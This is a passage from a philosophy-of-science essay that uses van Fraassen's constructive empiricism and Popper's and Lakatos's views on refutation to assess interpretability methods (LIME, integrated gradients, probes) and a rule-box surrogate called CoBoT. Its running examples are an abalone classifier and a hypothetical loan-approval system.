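The software's internals are observable for applicants as well as for the lender's engineers. Applicants lack access, but one who had the engineers' password would see the same numbers. The engineers have ordinary eyes, so they are not analogous to the humanoids, and including them in the community doesn't change what is observable for it.

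A closer match for Churchland's humanoids would be someone who could glance at 128 activations and see that the network had picked out a large, heavy shell, the way most people recognise a face. If such people existed and we accepted them as colleagues, van Fraassen would presumably say that the limit of what is observable had moved. Actual researchers have to use tools to infer such descriptions, which are theories about the readings.

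### Whether an empiricist should want to see more

Dellsén's objection follows Rosen's story of an archaeologist who could protect a theory by destroying a dig site. A scientific community can widen what it observes by admitting members with better senses or by improving the senses of its existing members. Suppose beings who can see electromagnetic fields ask to join. A theory of electromagnetism that is right about everything observable today may be wrong about what they see. If success in science means empirical adequacy, admitting them could turn a successful theory into a failure, so scientists have some reason to turn them away. A realist has no such reason, because admitting them would not change whether the theory is true. In practice, scientists improve their powers of observation whenever they can, and Dellsén sees no sign that they worry about this risk.

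An empiricist might answer that changing what counts as an observation is like changing the rules of a game. If chess officials decided to count stalemate as a win, nobody would judge past players by the new rules. Dellsén replies that scientists are like a player preparing for the next tournament, who cares about the rules that will apply there.

In 2024, van Fraassen replied to this objection by suggesting that science may have more than one aim. Dellsén had anticipated a similar reply, in which the empiricist adds wider observation as a second aim. Adding this aim looks ad hoc coming from an empiricist, whereas a realist can easily explain why science would have it, because seeing more helps people find out what is true.

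In his other reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out, van Fraassen considers what the newcomers might report. If their reports fit the theory, there is no problem. If the reports contradict the theory but the original members can reproduce them with instruments, the theory was already inadequate because it failed to fit the instrument readings. If the reports contradict the theory and the original members cannot reproduce them, van Fraassen says the original members may reasonably decline to count them as observations at all.

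This caution works badly for software, though it is sensible towards strange beings. Suppose that, according to an explanation, the lender's software uses only income and debt, but an engineer reports that the code also reads the applicant's postcode. Outsiders who can submit test applications could vary the postcode and see whether any decision changes. If they can't submit any, then under van Fraassen's reply they can set aside the engineer's report, which may be the only evidence against the explanation. Yet a second engineer could check the same file, and the outsiders can't do so only because the lender won't let them see the code.

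In *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, a reply to Dellsén's paper of the same title, Gava (2024) argues that nobody ever knows that a theory is empirically adequate, so nobody has a known success to protect. Gava adds that if the mere chance of being right were a reason to stop looking, realists would have the same reason, since their theories might already be true.

That seems a good defence of van Fraassen's standard, but it does not apply to the standard of fit to date, because a maintainer can know that a surrogate has met it. If someone added activations to the record, a surrogate with a perfect score would immediately fail, and the update procedure might be unable to repair it. In the 2026 demonstration, that procedure redraws rules about input values, and these rules cannot refer to activations, so someone would have to design a new kind of surrogate. A maintainer who wants to avoid this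 work has a stronger motive to keep internals out of the record than to avoid unusual queries.

Van Fraassen's view of instruments could let readings of a model's internals count as observations. Gava reports that he regards microscopes as "engines of creation", which produce new observable phenomena, such as images, that theories then have to fit. On this view, activations displayed on an engineer's screen are phenomena whatever one believes about the network behind them, and an empirically adequate theory of the whole machine has to fit them. Dellsén's paper ends with a suggestion that would have a similar effect, which is that theories could be required to fit whatever is observable for the community at any time, past or future. The lender would then gain nothing by delaying access to the internals until next year.

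### Calibrating an attribution method

If attribution methods are instruments, people need some way to tell whether they work. Van Fraassen compares microscopes with reflections. We trust the reflection of a tree in a lake because we can also look at the tree and check that the tree, its reflection and our position are related as geometry predicts. We cannot check a microscope's image of a paramecium this way, because nobody sees a paramecium without a microscope.

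Attribution methods are easier to check than microscopes, because an analyst can try them on a model simple enough to read. Under rule A, "approve if income exceeds 50", debt has no effect, so a sound method should give debt a score of about zero. Passing such tests is encouraging, but the analyst still has to assume that the method works as well on a network that nobody can read. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that agreement between unrelated kinds of microscope justified a similar assumption.

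Another check is to run the instrument where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the scan that predicted the type of photograph, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

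In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Some methods gave very different maps, as they should. Others, including guided backpropagation, produced maps much like the originals, so their maps cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

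The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concern probes, which are simple models trained to read some property off a network's activations. The researchers ran 1,000 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, and averaged the activations at each layer. They then trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and calculated

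p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them gave the probe a score at least as high as trained BERT did. With 100 copies the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. At every layer of trained BERT, the probe beat random guessing by a wide margin. At no layer was it significantly better than on the random copies. A likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which ones go with praise.

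Two further tests gave more mixed results. In a part-of-speech test on 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random. In the geography test, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the model Pythia-160m. This time they kept the model's embeddings, the vectors it starts with for each word or part of a word, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and probes could still recover about 38% after all the random layers. The trained layers did better, clearly so towards the end of the network. They had therefore added some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

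None of this tests LIME. For attribution methods, the paper suggests measuring how well the scores correlate with the effects of intervening on the model, and comparing the result with the same measurement on randomised networks. Müller and colleagues could easily do this with 100 random versions of their abalone network. They would need to interpret the results carefully because a random network, unlike a dead salmon, still turns inputs into outputs. Some inputs affect those outputs more than others, and a good attribution method should pick this up. It would be worrying if the scores stayed much the same whichever network was being explained.

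### What a well-calibrated score leaves open

Even an exactly computed score may not answer a user's question. Suppose a lender looks only at income, and that applicants earn 30, 40, 50 or 60 in equal numbers. Lender P approves applicants who earn 50 or 60. Lender Q approves those who earn 60 and, through a scheme for low earners, those who earn 30. Each approves half of all applicants, so the base value is 0.5. Both reject an applicant who earns 40, an output of 0. Income is the only feature, so its SHAP score is the whole difference, −0.5, for both lenders. The score therefore doesn't show that a rise to 50 would get this applicant a loan from P but not from Q.

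Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that someone who uses the scores from certain attribution methods to infer how a model would respond to a changed feature may do no better than by guessing. The result applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus a baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The proof also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks. Querying the model repeatedly can work better than relying on the scores.

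*The Dead Salmons* cites this as showing that no attribution method satisfies intuitive requirements across broad classes of model, but the theorem covers only complete and linear methods. It doesn't directly apply to LIME with its usual settings, because LIME's scores need not add up in the required way. The theorem is also a worst-case result. Scores may be informative about a particular network, but someone has to show that they are, most directly by changing the features and running the network.

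### LIME scores in the record

Müller and colleagues added LIME scores to their record because many surrogates can match the same outputs using different rules, and the scores narrow the choice. For each abalone, their program records the network's predicted class. LIME then tests 5,000 random variations of the input and scores each feature for that class. The program keeps the features with the highest positive scores, up to three, and groups abalone that have the same set. Within each group, it draws boxes, which are ranges of values for the chosen features, and gives each box one class.

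Müller and colleagues say that the scores do not reveal the network's real reasoning, and they class the scores as a pragmatic virtue. But they also allow boxes from different groups to overlap, on the grounds that the scores showed that the network "used different sets of features for its decision". This reason depends on claims about the network itself, such as "The network used shell weight". The record contains only statements about what happened when someone ran LIME on the network, such as "LIME gave shell weight a score of 0.12".

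Random sampling makes the record less stable than it looks. Suppose the four highest scores for an abalone are 0.20, 0.11, 0.051 and 0.049. A second run with different random variations could easily swap the last two, which would change the top three features and put the abalone in a different group with different boxes. The surrogate might have no box for it in that group, even though neither the abalone nor the network had changed. Fixing the random seed would make the result repeatable but no more accurate. It would be better to run LIME many times and record how often each feature is in the top three.

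The choice of attribution method matters even more. In 2025, Müller and colleagues also tried integrated gradients on an abalone network. With up to two features per abalone, integrated gradients produced 18 different feature sets and LIME produced six. They saw no principled way to decide which method is correct and recommended using whichever is most practical. But such a large disagreement is a reason to find out why the methods differ before treating their outputs as observations of the model.

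The scores also pass information about the network's decision to the surrogate. Suppose LIME scores income at −0.3 and debt at +0.1 in favour of approval for the rejected applicant who earned 40 and owed 10. Because there are only two possible decisions, the scores in favour of rejection have the opposite signs, +0.3 for income and −0.1 for debt. The software rejected this applicant, so the program explains the rejection and records income as the important feature. If it had explained approval, it would have recorded debt. The feature set therefore depends partly on the decision, and the surrogate then uses that set to reproduce the decision.

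At worst, this could make agreement worthless. If an attribution method marked income for every approval and debt for every rejection, a surrogate would need only two wide boxes, "approve" for the income group and "reject" for the debt group. It would match every decision by every lender, but nobody would learn anything from it.

The abalone surrogate shows signs of the same problem. It has 16 groups and only 20 boxes, and every group needs at least one box, so at least 12 groups have exactly one. Each box has a single class, so in those groups the feature set alone determines the class. Müller and colleagues noticed that the classes seemed to be separable "by feature alone" but did not ask whether their way of computing the scores was responsible.

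The results from 2025 fit this pattern. With LIME and up to four features, the abalone surrogate had 12 groups and 13 boxes, and was correct on 98% of test cases. With integrated gradients and up to two features, it had 18 groups and 72 boxes, and was correct on 87%. In both cases, the program ran the network and computed scores for the network's own answer before looking for a matching box, so neither figure measures prediction in the ordinary sense.

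The feature sets may predict the class simply because the network really relies on different features for different classes. Müller and colleagues could check this by computing every score for one fixed class, whatever the network predicted, and measuring how well the feature sets still predict the network's answers. Any drop in accuracy would show how much of it had come from the choice of which class to explain. People who ask why a model made a decision already know what it decided, so an explanation may use that information. But if the decision helps to select the box, the box's agreement with the decision is weak evidence that the surrogate is any good.

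### Who may discard an observation

If all of an abalone's LIME scores are negative, it has no feature set and belongs to no group. The 2026 demonstration rejects such observations. This rule seems to have made no difference there, since the surrogate covers all 4,177 available samples, but the 2025 preprint by Müller and colleagues shows how much it could remove. On Breast-w, a data set with two classes and nine features, LIME gave usable scores for only 4,431 of 10,000 cases. The other 5,569, or about 56%, had no positive score. The surrogate was right about only 46% or 47% of the test cases, depending on how many features it could use. The 2026 rule would exclude those 5,569 cases, so a surrogate could be reported as matching every available observation even if it could not explain more than half of the data.

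Scientists may reject erroneous measurements, as Müller and colleagues note, but a sample can make sense without any supporting features, which they deny. Suppose a lender approves 95% of applicants, and one applicant's slightly low income and slightly high debt each reduce the chance of approval by five percentage points. The chance is still 85%, so the lender approves. Both scores are negative, and they correctly indicate that the applicant got the loan despite both features. LIME's formula includes a constant term that can represent the 95%. The negative scores on Breast-w may have arisen this way, or LIME may have malfunctioned. Müller and colleagues did not try to find out which. They switched to integrated gradients, which did not have the problem, and justified the switch by citing pragmatic virtue. Convenience is a fair reason to choose a tool, but it is not evidence that LIME's scores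 were wrong.

The rule also conflicts with their own account of adequacy, which requires a theory to be able to represent any possible measurement outcome. A row of negative scores is a possible outcome, so a surrogate that cannot represent it is inadequate by that definition.

Even if LIME had malfunctioned, this would not justify discarding the network's decisions, because nobody disputes which class the network assigned to each of the 5,569 cases. The maintainer could keep each input and output, mark the attribution as missing, and still require the surrogate to match the output.

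The program applies its rule automatically, which is safer than leaving each case to someone who wants the surrogate to look good. But the same people choose the rule, the attribution method and the type of surrogate. They also decide what to do when two observations conflict and no choice among the features with positive scores can separate them. Müller and colleagues propose that the maintainers change what counts as an observation and rebuild the record. A maintainer could blame the instrument for every persistent failure of the surrogate this way.

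The reasons for rejecting a score should therefore not depend on the surrogate. Maintainers can reject a score because LIME's formula fits its own 5,000 samples badly, since anyone can check that without knowing what the surrogate looks like. They should not reject one because the surrogate has no group for the case. They should also keep rejected entries open to inspection and publish how many there are. Perfect agreement on Breast-w would impress few readers if they knew that 5,569 of the 10,000 cases had been left out.

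## Acceptance and revision: keeping an explanation in step with the evidence

Whatever the maintainers of a record include in it, a new entry will eventually contradict their explanation. A surrogate that matched all of a lender's decisions yesterday may be wrong about the first applicant today. Van Fraassen's idea of acceptance is relevant here because it involves a commitment about the future as well as a belief. Müller and colleagues turned that commitment into a program that revises the surrogate whenever it fails. Because the program can nearly always restore the fit, it is less clear how much the fit should count in the explanation's favor.

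### Belief and commitment

For van Fraassen, accepting a theory involves believing that it is empirically adequate and also making a commitment to it, which is partly a bet. Scientists wager that they can account for all the relevant phenomena "without giving up that theory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They may choose which theory to bet on for practical reasons. Someone who accepts a theory strongly will also answer questions in its terms, as though it were true. A loan officer who accepts rule A can tell an applicant "your income was too low" without having an opinion about whether the software compares income with a threshold.

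Müller and colleagues call their version of an accepted theory a scientific theory of a black box (SToBB). Its update procedure serves as the commitment. The designers specify a hypothesis class, the family of surrogates the procedure may choose from. When an observation contradicts the current surrogate, the procedure replaces that surrogate with another from the family.

It is unclear whether a user of such a system is betting that the current surrogate will survive or that some member of the family will always fit. Users will often lose the first bet and may be unable to lose the second. The second reading is closer to van Fraassen, who treats a theory as a family of models, and Müller and colleagues draw the same parallel with their hypothesis class.

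### How CoBoT revises its boxes

The program that drew the boxes for the abalone network is the Constructive Box Theoriser, or CoBoT. It starts with no boxes and takes observations one at a time:

1. It runs the black box on the new input and stores the class it returns, called the label, with a feature subset: the features with the highest positive attribution scores for that class, up to a limit k.
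2. It searches the boxes for that feature subset. If one of them contains the input and has the right class, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise it revises the boxes and merges them where it can. It takes the two closest boxes of the same class and tries to replace them with one box around both. If the larger box would overlap another box for the same features, CoBoT undoes the merge. It continues until no more merges are possible.

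Three situations trigger a revision. If the feature subset is new, CoBoT creates a box that contains only the new case. If the subset has boxes but the case lies outside all of them, CoBoT gives the case its own box and tries to merge it with others. If the case lies inside a box of the wrong class, CoBoT splits that box into a separate box for each case in it and merges again.

The limit k keeps rules short, but a short rule can leave out a feature that matters. Suppose k is 1 and income always has the highest score. The lender approves someone who earns 60 and owes 10, and rejects someone who earns 60 and owes 25. CoBoT stores both as an income of 60, so no box can separate them. It raises k to 2, rebuilds all the boxes from the stored observations, and saves the old version and the conflicting case for inspection. The rules get longer because Müller and colleagues put adequacy ahead of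 readability. If two cases still conflict when the rules use every feature with a positive score, the maintainers have to change what they record.

### Six loan decisions

Suppose income and debt both have positive scores for every applicant, so there is only one feature subset. CoBoT puts the lender's two known approvals, (60, 10) and (70, 15), in a box with incomes from 60 to 70 and debts from 10 to 15. It puts the two rejections, (40, 10) and (30, 25), in a box with incomes from 30 to 40 and debts from 10 to 25. Müller and colleagues define compression as 1 minus the ratio of boxes to cases, which here is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

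The lender then rejects an applicant at (65, 30), which is outside both boxes. A box around this applicant and the earlier rejections would span incomes from 30 to 65 and debts from 10 to 30, so it would overlap the approve box. The new case therefore stays in its own box, and compression falls to 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

Next the lender rejects an applicant at (68, 12). Rule A, rule B and the rule that subtracts debt from income would all have approved this person, so the software must be doing something else. The case falls inside the approve box, so CoBoT dissolves that box. The two approvals cannot merge again, because any box around both would contain the new rejection, but the two most recent rejections can merge. That leaves four boxes for six cases, and compression falls to 0.33.

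| Income | Debt | Decision | Cases in the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 to 40 | 10 to 25 | reject | 2 |
| 65 to 68 | 12 to 30 | reject | 2 |
| 60 | 10 | approve | 1 |
| 70 | 15 | approve | 1 |

The surrogate still matches every decision, but it now predicts approval only for people whose income and debt are identical to those of someone the lender has already approved.

The explanations that applicants receive get worse too. In the 2026 version, when a user asks about a case that does not fit, CoBoT first revises the boxes and then returns the one that now fits. The applicant at (65, 30) would learn that the lender rejects people who earn exactly 65 and owe exactly 30. The applicant at (68, 12) would receive a rule covering incomes from 65 to 68 and debts from 12 to 30, which did not exist until that applicant asked. The 2025 version by Müller and colleagues would have returned "Not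 Covered" to one and "Wrong Label" to the other. Those messages were less satisfying but gave users information they needed. The newer version could easily add a note that a rule is new and rests on two cases.

The boxes also depend on the order in which cases arrive, so two maintainers with identical records could give the same person different answers. If the first five cases had come in the order (30, 25), (65, 30), (60, 10), (70, 15), (40, 10), CoBoT would have merged the first two into a reject box with incomes from 30 to 65 and debts from 25 to 30, and left (40, 10) by itself. An applicant who earns 50 and owes 27 falls in a reject box under this order but in no box under the original one. The reverse is true for an applicant who earns 35 and owes 15.

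### Results on real data

In the 2026 demonstration by Müller and colleagues, 187 of the 4,177 abalone, or 4.5%, triggered an update. The final surrogate's 20 boxes give a compression of 0.995, and only two contain just one case. The limit k started at 3 and never rose, so no rule has more than three conditions. The network classified only 64% of the abalone correctly, but that does not count against the surrogate, which only has to match the network.

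Sixteen of the 187 updates must have been first appearances, one for each of the 16 feature subsets. The published statistics do not show how many of the other 171 were cases outside every box, for which the surrogate had no prediction, and how many were cases inside a box of the wrong class, which the surrogate had misclassified.

The 2025 paper also reports performance on new cases. Müller and colleagues used the abalone, Breast-w, and Dry Bean data sets, the last of which has seven classes and 16 features. They held back 626 cases from abalone and 1,050 from each of the others, and varied the attribution method and k. The table below lists the runs by the share of logged cases that triggered an update. It leaves out three Breast-w runs in which LIME failed to give usable scores for most cases.

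| Data set | Attribution method | k | Cases triggering an update | Boxes | Accuracy on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast-w | Integrated gradients | 2 | 4% | 62 | 98% |
| Abalone | LIME | 4 | 9% | 13 | 98% |
| Dry Bean | LIME | 2 | 10% | 71 | 97% |
| Abalone | LIME | 6 | 11% | 17 | 96% |
| Abalone | LIME | 2 | 13% | 74 | 91% |
| Dry Bean | Integrated gradients | 2 | 15% | 130 | 94% |
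| Breast-w | Integrated gradients | 4 | 16% | 252 | 92% |
| Abalone | Integrated gradients | 2 | 20% | 72 | 87% |
| Breast-w | Integrated gradients | 6 | 23% | 440 | 87% |
| Dry Bean | LIME | 4 | 24% | 194 | 87% |
| Abalone | Integrated gradients | 4 | 27% | 99 | 84% |
| Abalone | Integrated gradients | 6 | 30% | 136 | 83% |
| Dry Bean | Integrated gradients | 4 | 30% | 359 | 81% |
| Dry Bean | LIME | 6 | 33% | 304 | 81% |
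| Dry Bean | Integrated gradients | 6 | 38% | 588 | 74% |

All 15 surrogates matched every case in their logs, so the adequacy requirement does not distinguish between them. Their accuracy on new cases ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, but these figures do not measure unaided prediction, because CoBoT receives the network's answer first. Most failures were cases that fell in no box, rather than in a box of the wrong class. In nearly every run, the share of new cases that fell in any box equalled the share that fell in a box of the right class.

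Higher values of k usually made results worse. With more features to combine, the cases spread over more subsets, so each subset had fewer cases to build boxes from. In the run at the bottom of the table, CoBoT made 588 boxes for 5,445 cases, and 283 of them held only one case. Müller and colleagues suggest that longer rules may need more data.

### A procedure that is never at risk

If CoBoT uses all the features, and the black box always gives the same output for the same input, then some system of boxes will fit any record of decisions, if necessary by giving every case its own box. No set of lending decisions can therefore show that boxes are the wrong kind of explanation.

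In the lecture *Science*, Karl Popper (1957) recalls a similar worry from Vienna in 1919. He described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who had not seen the child but immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that it had presumably now become "thousand-and-one-fold". He suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of the theory and then counted it as support, though each showed only that the theory could accommodate it. The theory could also accommodate opposite behaviour. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save the child, both can be explained by feelings of inferiority, with the first man needing to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a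 rescue.

The same complaint applies to the SToBB framework. According to Müller and colleagues, a SToBB grows stronger as observations accumulate, because its surrogate has to agree with more of them. But once CoBoT has revised the boxes, an observation that the surrogate got wrong adds as much to the total as one it got right. The 4,177 abalone that the final surrogate matches include the 187 that earlier versions did not match.

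Popper allowed that people can always save a theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it, but thought that such ad hoc revisions lower its scientific status. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he proposed rules to guard against them. An added hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system rules out more than before. If someone has rescued a system by other means, scientists should test it again. Popper also conceded that judging whether a system is empirical requires looking at how people treat it when evidence contradicts it, because its logical form doesn't show this.

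This last point is a partial defence of Müller and colleagues. A procedure for revising theories does not need to be refutable, any more than the practice of doing experiments does. Each version of the surrogate should be refutable, and each one is. For example, the reject box for incomes from 30 to 40 and debts from 10 to 25 would be wrong if the lender approved anyone in it. The objection succeeds only against someone who treats the procedure's unbroken success as evidence for its latest boxes.

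We can roughly apply Popper's rule to the loan example by counting what each version rules out. The first two boxes cover 242 of the 20,301 possible applicants, including the four on record, so the surrogate makes 238 claims that new cases could refute. After the revision for (65, 30), it covers 243 applicants, five of them on record, which again leaves 238. That revision added no refutable claims, so by Popper's rule it was a patch. The revision for (68, 12) raises the number to 248, which seems to satisfy the rule.

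Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, set a stricter test. In *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970), he argued that we should judge a series of theories rather than a single theory. A series is progressive if each new theory keeps the unrefuted content of the one before and makes new predictions, some of which are confirmed. Otherwise it is degenerating. By this test the revision for (68, 12) does badly. The old approve box covered 66 applicants, and the decision on only one of them had contradicted it. The new surrogate still predicts approval for two of the other 65 but drops that prediction for 63, though no decision had refuted it for them. It now predicts rejection for 15 of those 63 applicants and makes no prediction for the other 48.

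Even a better sequence of boxes would probably not have impressed Lakatos. He thought that moving from "this swan is white" to "all swans are white" is no progress, since it leads only to more white swans. A new fact has to be unlikely given what people already know. His favourite example, in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, which it did on schedule after both men had died. CoBoT's boxes never extend beyond recorded values, so they cannot make such a prediction. The subtraction rule can, because it implies that the lender would reject someone who earns 90 and owes 55, although nobody has tried anyone like that and rule A implies the opposite. Müller and colleagues present the tight boundaries as an advantage because they tie each box to observations. The boundaries do reduce the number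 of false claims, but mostly because the boxes make fewer claims overall.

### Telling progress from patching

Some of the statistics that Müller and colleagues collect can help distinguish a surrogate that is improving from one that is only being patched. The most useful is the share of cases that trigger an update. In the table of 2025 results, accuracy on new cases falls as this share rises, except in the run on abalone with LIME and a k of 2. This makes sense because every logged case was new when it arrived, so the share that needed no update is a running measure of how well the surrogate handles new cases.

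That running score also gives the best evidence that CoBoT does more than fix one case at a time. In all 15 runs, the finished surrogate did better on the held-back cases than it had on average while CoBoT was building it. In the worst run, 62% of logged cases needed no update, but the final accuracy was 74%. A lookup table would not improve like this, because each new row covers only its own case. Revision sometimes made the surrogate simpler too. In one abalone run, the number of boxes fell after about 1,100 cases and again near 1,600, as updates allowed CoBoT to merge boxes that had held one case each.

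A low update rate could still mislead maintainers. It falls if new applicants closely resemble old ones, and anyone could push it towards zero by submitting the same application repeatedly. Compression has a similar weakness, since it rises with every case that lands in an existing box. It also barely distinguishes good surrogates from bad ones on large records. Even the run with 588 boxes and 74% accuracy has a compression of 0.89. Of all 18 runs in 2025, the one with the fewest updates (58) and the fewest boxes (six) was on Breast-w, where LIME failed and the surrogate was right about only 47% of new cases.

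Predictions are harder to fake when they are recorded in advance. Popper insisted that people agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, because otherwise they can reinterpret whatever happens. CoBoT cannot currently make such predictions, because it starts by running the black box and uses the output to decide which features to look up. Before running the black box, a maintainer could instead find every box that contains the new input, whatever its features, and record a prediction if all those boxes have the same class. Anyone could later compare the dated predictions with the outputs, and separate wrong predictions from cases where no box contained the input or the boxes disagreed.

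Maintainers could also say in advance when they would give up on boxes. They might promise to try another kind of surrogate if more than 5% of the next 500 predictions are wrong, or if CoBoT has to raise k above 4. These thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but users would at least know that poor results could lead the maintainers to replace boxes.

A single conflicting case should not be enough to trigger such a change. In *Falsifiability*, Popper counts a theory as refuted only when scientists can reproduce an effect that contradicts it, because a stray report may be a mistake. CoBoT, by contrast, dissolves a whole box over one conflicting case. Before letting it do so for (68, 12), the lender's maintainer could rerun that application to rule out a logging error, then try (67, 12) and (68, 13). If the lender approves both neighbours, the rejection is probably an isolated exception. If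 it rejects them, the approve box was wrong about a whole region, and the results help the maintainer locate the boundary.

### Accepting a theory with known failures

Working scientists are often more relaxed about exceptions than Müller and colleagues. The philosopher Richard Healey pointed out in 2019 that scientists accept many theories they know do not fit all the observable phenomena, and keep using them as working hypotheses. If acceptance requires belief in empirical adequacy, these scientists are making a mistake. Lakatos notes, for example, that when Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that it could not properly explain the moon's motion. Newton's followers treated such failures as anomalies to work on, and sometimes turned them into successes. When a planet strayed from its calculated path, they could propose an unseen planet and calculate where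 to look for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two replies on van Fraassen's behalf. The first is that scientists who really believe a theory is inadequate have not accepted it. The second, more convincing reply is that acceptance comes in degrees. A scientist can mostly accept a theory by believing that it fits most of the phenomena and being fairly committed to working with it. Van Fraassen himself says that only unqualified acceptance involves the belief that a theory is empirically adequate.

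Müller and colleagues rule out the second reply because they treat adequacy as all or nothing. This strictness probably causes some of the patching. Since the surrogate may not get even one recorded case wrong, CoBoT has to fit (68, 12) immediately, and loses 63 predictions that may have been correct. A Newtonian would have kept the approve box, listed the rejection as an unsolved exception, and waited for more cases. The surrogate would then be wrong about one known applicant, whom the list would identify to everyone.

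Healey also criticised standards that are too easy to meet. Park (2019), in *Constructive Empiricism in a Social World*, quotes Healey's description of what Healey calls destructive empiricism, the view that science aims only at theories with some true observable consequences and that accepting a theory means believing no more than that it has them. Healey objects that scientists would then accept any theory built to accommodate existing data as soon as it did so, and "the burden of testing a theory would immediately be lifted". Park finds the objection baffling. After using general relativity to predict that light bends near massive objects, scientists went on to use it to predict gravitational waves, and Park thinks destructive empiricism can explain this perfectly well.

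Park's example shows that people may go on testing a theory they have accepted on weak grounds, but not that the weak standard gives them a reason to. A SToBB requires more than destructive empiricism does, since its surrogate must match everything on record. But CoBoT also builds its surrogates to fit existing data, and they qualify for acceptance as soon as they fit it. New applicants will keep testing the boxes whether or not anyone wants them to, but without recorded predictions or a stopping rule, failing those tests leads only to another revision.

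### When the model changes

All of this assumes that the black box stays the same. Müller and colleagues explicitly assume that the model never changes once trained, so every observation remains valid for as long as the SToBB exists. But lenders may retrain their models as the economy changes or new repayment data come in, and each stored decision and attribution score then describes a model that the lender no longer uses.

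Suppose the retrained model approves the applicant at (68, 12), whom the old one rejected, and the maintainer adds this decision to the same record. CoBoT now has two entries with the same income and debt but different decisions. It cannot separate them by raising k, because both features are already in use. Müller and colleagues mention two possible causes of such a conflict, too strict a limit on k and a faulty attribution method. Retraining is a third, which their assumption rules out. The same conflict would arise if the software used information missing from the record, such as a postcode, or made some of its decisions at random.

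The problem is worse if nobody resubmits an old application, because then no error appears. Suppose the record holds only the original four decisions, and the retrained model approves only people who earn more than 75. It rejects a new applicant at (62, 12), who falls inside the old approve box. CoBoT dissolves the box and finds new boxes that fit all five decisions. But the old model may well have approved this applicant, and the new model would reject the two people the old one approved. The surrogate would pass every check against the record, even though no single model produced all five decisions.

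A sudden rise in updates might alert the maintainer that the model has changed, but an influx of unusual applicants could also cause one. The maintainer can tell the two apart by rerunning some old inputs, because a fixed model without randomness must repeat its earlier answers. The 2026 paper leaves methods for detecting an outdated record to future work, but this check is simple enough to schedule every week.

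Müller and colleagues would start a new SToBB once they know the model has changed, and would reuse the old inputs, which still mark regions of interest. For the abalone network, this means running 4,177 inputs again. With LIME's 5,000 variations for each, the network would run about 21 million times, which is trivial for a network this small but could be slow or expensive for a large one. Without the old inputs, the new surrogate would start with an empty record, and early surrogates are the least reliable. In the loan example, all six cases triggered an update. A lender that retrains every month and starts with an empty record each time might never get past this early stage.

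The lender should also keep the old record, since people may dispute decisions the old model made. If the maintainer has run the same inputs through both models, comparing the two records will also identify every past applicant whose result would now be different. Some applicants refused under the old model would presumably want to know that they would be approved under the new one.

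## Usefulness and idealisation: when a false explanation is good enough

A surrogate that gets even one recorded decision wrong fails Müller and colleagues' test, however helpful it is. But scientists often explain things with theories they know to be false. Van Fraassen's examples, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include Newton's theory of gravitation, which explains the tides, and Bohr's theory of the atom, which explained the spectrum of hydrogen. Nobody now thinks either theory is true. Van Fraassen therefore treats a theory's power to explain as a reason to use it, not a reason to believe it. If false theories can explain, perhaps false surrogates can too, but that depends on what the person asking wants to know and what the surrogate gets wrong.

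### Explanations as answers to why-questions

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) describes an explanation as an answer to a why-question. In his example, a guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower is spoiling tea on the terrace. The host replies that he built the tower 175 feet high in memory of Marie Antoinette, and that its height determines the length of the shadow. A housemaid later tells the guest that the host had murdered a maid he loved, and that he made the tower tall enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he first declared his love. Both accounts rely on the same trigonometry, but the housemaid's reverses the host's explanation by using the shadow to explain the tower's height.

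Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, set out van Fraassen's formal version, in which a why-question has three parts, ⟨P, X, R⟩. The topic, P, is the fact the person asks about. The contrast class, X, contains the topic and the alternatives the person has in mind. The relevance relation, R, specifies the kind of reason they want. "Because A" is a relevant answer if A bears the relation R to the topic and its contrast class. The question arises only if what people already know implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and does not rule out every relevant answer.

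Suppose again that the lender's software subtracts debt from income and approves when the result exceeds 40. It rejects an applicant who earns 45 and owes 10, and the applicant asks why, wanting to know which figure made the difference. If the applicant has in mind a colleague who earns 60, owes 10 and got a loan, the contrast class contains the statements that the lender rejected the applicant and that it rejected the colleague. The two owe the same amount, so the answer is the applicant's lower income. If the applicant is thinking instead of a friend who earns 45, owes 2 and got a loan, the answer is the applicant's larger debt, although the topic and the relevance relation have not changed.

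Rule A, "approve if income exceeds 50", gives the right answer about the colleague but is useless for the question about the friend, because it implies that the lender rejected the friend too.

Changing the relevance relation would change the answer again. An applicant who wants the lender to justify the decision needs a reason such as "people with finances like yours have often failed to repay", which neither rule A nor the software's own formula contains.

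### Putting the question before the method

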